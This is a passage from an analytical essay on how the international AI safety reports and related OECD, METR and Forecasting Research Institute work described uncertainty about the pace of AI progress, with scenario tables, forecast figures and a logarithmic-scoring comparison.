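The IPCC's scale has problems too. Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that many readers took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, even when they could look up the definitions. The IPCC also avoids giving probabilities for how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which is the question most like this one. Emissions depend on future choices, so the IPCC estimates the warming that would follow from each of several scenarios.

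The pace of AI also depends on choices, especially about investment and regulation. But much of the disagreement is about technical questions, such as whether reasoning skills learned in mathematics will carry over to law. Experts can reasonably give probabilities for those if they assume that investment continues.

### The right to dissent

The interim report has a page for objections that members of the Expert Advisory Panel asked to have noted. It lists two, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who then worked at Science Foundation Ireland.

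Seoighe first objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that it described the future of AI as undecided, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked for more on the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the supply of information, and on assessing threats to human rights before developers build and deploy a system. He considered the lack of material on human rights a significant omission.

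The first objection has some force for the chapters on risk, which describe many harms and few benefits because that was the report's purpose. It is weaker on the pace of progress, where the strongest wording came from the experts who expected a slowdown. In January 2025, Bengio warned in the key findings that uncertainty can make people fatalistic, and stressed that people's choices would determine what happens. He may have been responding to Seoighe, though the interim report had already made a similar point about choices.

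No panel member asked for a dissenting note about the pace of AI, even though the contributors wrote that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major". One reason may be that a range from slow to extremely rapid progress leaves little to object to. Also, only the panel of government nominees had the right to dissent, and many of the researchers with strong views on the subject were writers or senior advisers. Neither of the two full reports has a section for differing views.

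### The OECD scenarios

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues drew on new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. Bengio wrote in the foreword that this would give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the OECD's four scenarios. Each describes the best AI systems of 2030 and compares their progress with the history of another technology.

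| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs detailed prompts and checking | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the general direction | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
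| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, but robots still mostly lag behind | DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

To develop their scenarios of AI progress, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research published up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts and extrapolated existing trends. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues scored each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and robotics, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. In the fastest scenario, AI scores 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two that involve physical work. In late 2024, AI's score for problem solving was 2.

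They modelled acceleration by assuming that each doubling in the length of task AI can finish takes 10% less time than the one before. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025. If this doubled every seven months from October 2025, it would double about eight times by mid-2030 and reach roughly 650 hours, or four months of full-time work. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time, there would be about 16 doublings by then, and the horizon would reach roughly 150,000 hours, or 75 working years. A small, steady change in pace is therefore enough to turn the third scenario into a far more extreme one.

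Hobbs and colleagues gave the scenarios no probabilities, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule any of them out. But they asked the nine experts what they expected. The answers matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues, although every expert thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

Bengio and colleagues reproduced the scenarios without that finding, and wrote that there was "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". Both statements can be true, since experts could still disagree about which of the two remaining scenarios was more likely. But it would have helped policymakers to know that these experts mostly expected neither a stall nor human-level AI by 2030.

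The scenarios are not an independent check on the series either. Bengio was one of the nine experts, and six others were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Another, Jonas Sandbrink, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which provides part of the secretariat. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, had no obvious connection to the series.

### Forecasts with numbers

Unlike earlier editions, the 2026 edition included testable predictions, which came from the Forecasting Research Institute's work. Besides making forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark, experts expected that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 and that self-driving vehicles would still be in limited use that year.

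The only forecast about the overall pace came from the pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the institute. Experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that AI would make six years' progress within a two-year period before 2029. The study measured progress by the growth of effective compute.

The study included only eight experts and ten superforecasters. The median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so one expert changing their answer could move it noticeably. METR warned that some of the statistics were fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Bengio and colleagues called it a pilot study but did not say how many people took part.

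The reported rise to 18%, which assumed that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects, applied only to the superforecasters. The experts' median barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%. The correct figures show that one observable result would settle most of the disagreement between the two groups about pace.

Agreement about the pace of AI progress would not settle the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about its consequences. METR asked both groups about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI progress did not close the gap, so advisers who agree about the pace could still give a government opposite advice.

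### Why so wide a range may be justified

Experts who made narrower forecasts have often been wrong. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to both year-end forecasts. A confident forecast of moderate progress in the reports would have served governments badly in 2026.

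Governments can also use a range without knowing how likely each part of it is. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, presents its scenarios as tools for testing policies, not as predictions. Officials can ask whether a planned law would still work if AI stopped improving, and whether it would work if AI could do most office jobs. A law that would work in both cases is a good one even if nobody can predict which will happen.

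Unlikely outcomes can also matter a great deal. Suppose an extremely rapid advance would cost an unprepared country $100 billion and a prepared one nothing. Spending $2 billion on preparation would be worthwhile if the chance of such an advance were above 2%. A minister who knows only that experts take the possibility seriously has good enough reason to spend the money.

### What a wide range leaves out

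The same example shows when a range without probabilities stops being useful. If preparation cost $40 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 40%. A minister who has read that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid does not know whether the chance is 5% or 60%, and so cannot tell whether to prepare. Ministers need expert advice most when precautions are expensive, because cheap ones are easy to justify without it.

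A scoring rule can put a number on how much a forecast tells its reader. The logarithmic score is

score = ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts have lower scores. The table compares four invented forecasters.

| Forecast (slow / rapid / extremely rapid) | Score if slow | Score if rapid | Score if extremely rapid |
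|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | −1.61 | −0.69 | −1.20 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | −2.30 | −0.22 | −2.30 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | −0.22 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

The first forecaster gets the same score whatever happens, and someone who knew nothing about AI could get it too. The third forecaster does much better than that if progress is rapid and much worse if it is not. To beat the first forecaster on average, someone who gives one outcome 80% must be right at least 58% of the time. An expert who cannot manage that should hedge, but can still lean a little towards one outcome, as the second forecaster does.

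Bengio and his writers gave no probabilities for the three paces, so nobody can score their range. Treating each pace as one-third likely would be unfair, because they never said the three were equally likely. Leaving out probabilities protects them from being wrong, but it also prevents them from learning from their record as a weather forecaster can. If they had published even rough probabilities in May 2024, they could have checked them in 2026 and explained what they had changed.

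### How opinion moved in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects the kind of numbers the reports lacked, through a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Such surveys can also be misinterpreted. In 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute wrongly reported as the chance that experts gave the scenario. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error.

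By spring 2026, experts expected AI to matter somewhat more than they had nine months earlier. Those who answered both times raised their average rating for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a 1-to-10 scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

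Their forecasts of time horizons look surprisingly slow. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. The long-term trend was a doubling every seven months, which would lead from METR's May result to eight hours in early 2027. Together, the two expert medians imply a sharp slowdown, although they come from separate questions and no single expert necessarily held both views.

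The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039.

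Leaders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, thinks AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is two to three years away, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The definitions differ, which explains part of the gap, and both men have a commercial interest in the success of AI. Neither is listed as a contributor to the reports, though Google DeepMind was among the companies that reviewed drafts of the two full reports.

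Three people who did contribute take a different position. Sayash Kapoor was a writer on both full reports, Rishi Bommasani on all three full-length editions, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to all three. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast its effects arrive.

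If they are right, AI could improve rapidly and still change most workplaces slowly, so a single scale from slow to extremely rapid mixes up two questions. Bengio and colleagues partly separated these questions in 2026, noting that medical AI often takes another three to five years to reach wide use after it matches people at diagnosis in research, whereas programming assistants took one to four years.

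In July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, published its *Preliminary Report*. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This implies that AI was improving quickly in 2026, but it is not a forecast of whether progress would speed up. The panel also warns that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it, as Bengio had argued in the January 2025 report. That is a good reason to give policymakers even rough probabilities early.

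### Which pace came closest

Progress from 2024 to 2026 was rapid, if measured by the length of software tasks that AI agents can finish. The reports never defined their terms, but one reasonable choice is to call progress rapid if it roughly keeps up with the 2019 to 2025 trend, when task length doubled every seven months, and extremely rapid if it is at least three times as fast, the threshold in METR's pilot study. Extremely rapid progress would then mean doubling every 71 days or less. METR's fit for models released after 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, about 1.7 times as fast as the old trend. The fastest rate within its margin of error, 104 days, is about twice as fast.

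The pace of progress depends on the field. AI went from olympiad medals to the Riemann proof in 16 months, which most people would call extremely rapid progress. Household robots improved much more slowly, at least until early 2026.

The experts who thought in May 2024 that a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome were wrong about the next two and a half years, at least for software and mathematics. The OECD's first scenario, in which AI stops improving after 2025, did not happen either, since agents learned to finish much longer software tasks during 2026. A plateau could still begin later, as Hobbs and colleagues acknowledged.

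The ranges are still too wide to test. The judgment that experts disagreed about the pace of progress has held up, and the gap between Legg's 65% chance before 2028 and the survey's roughly 20% by 2039 suggests that they still disagree.
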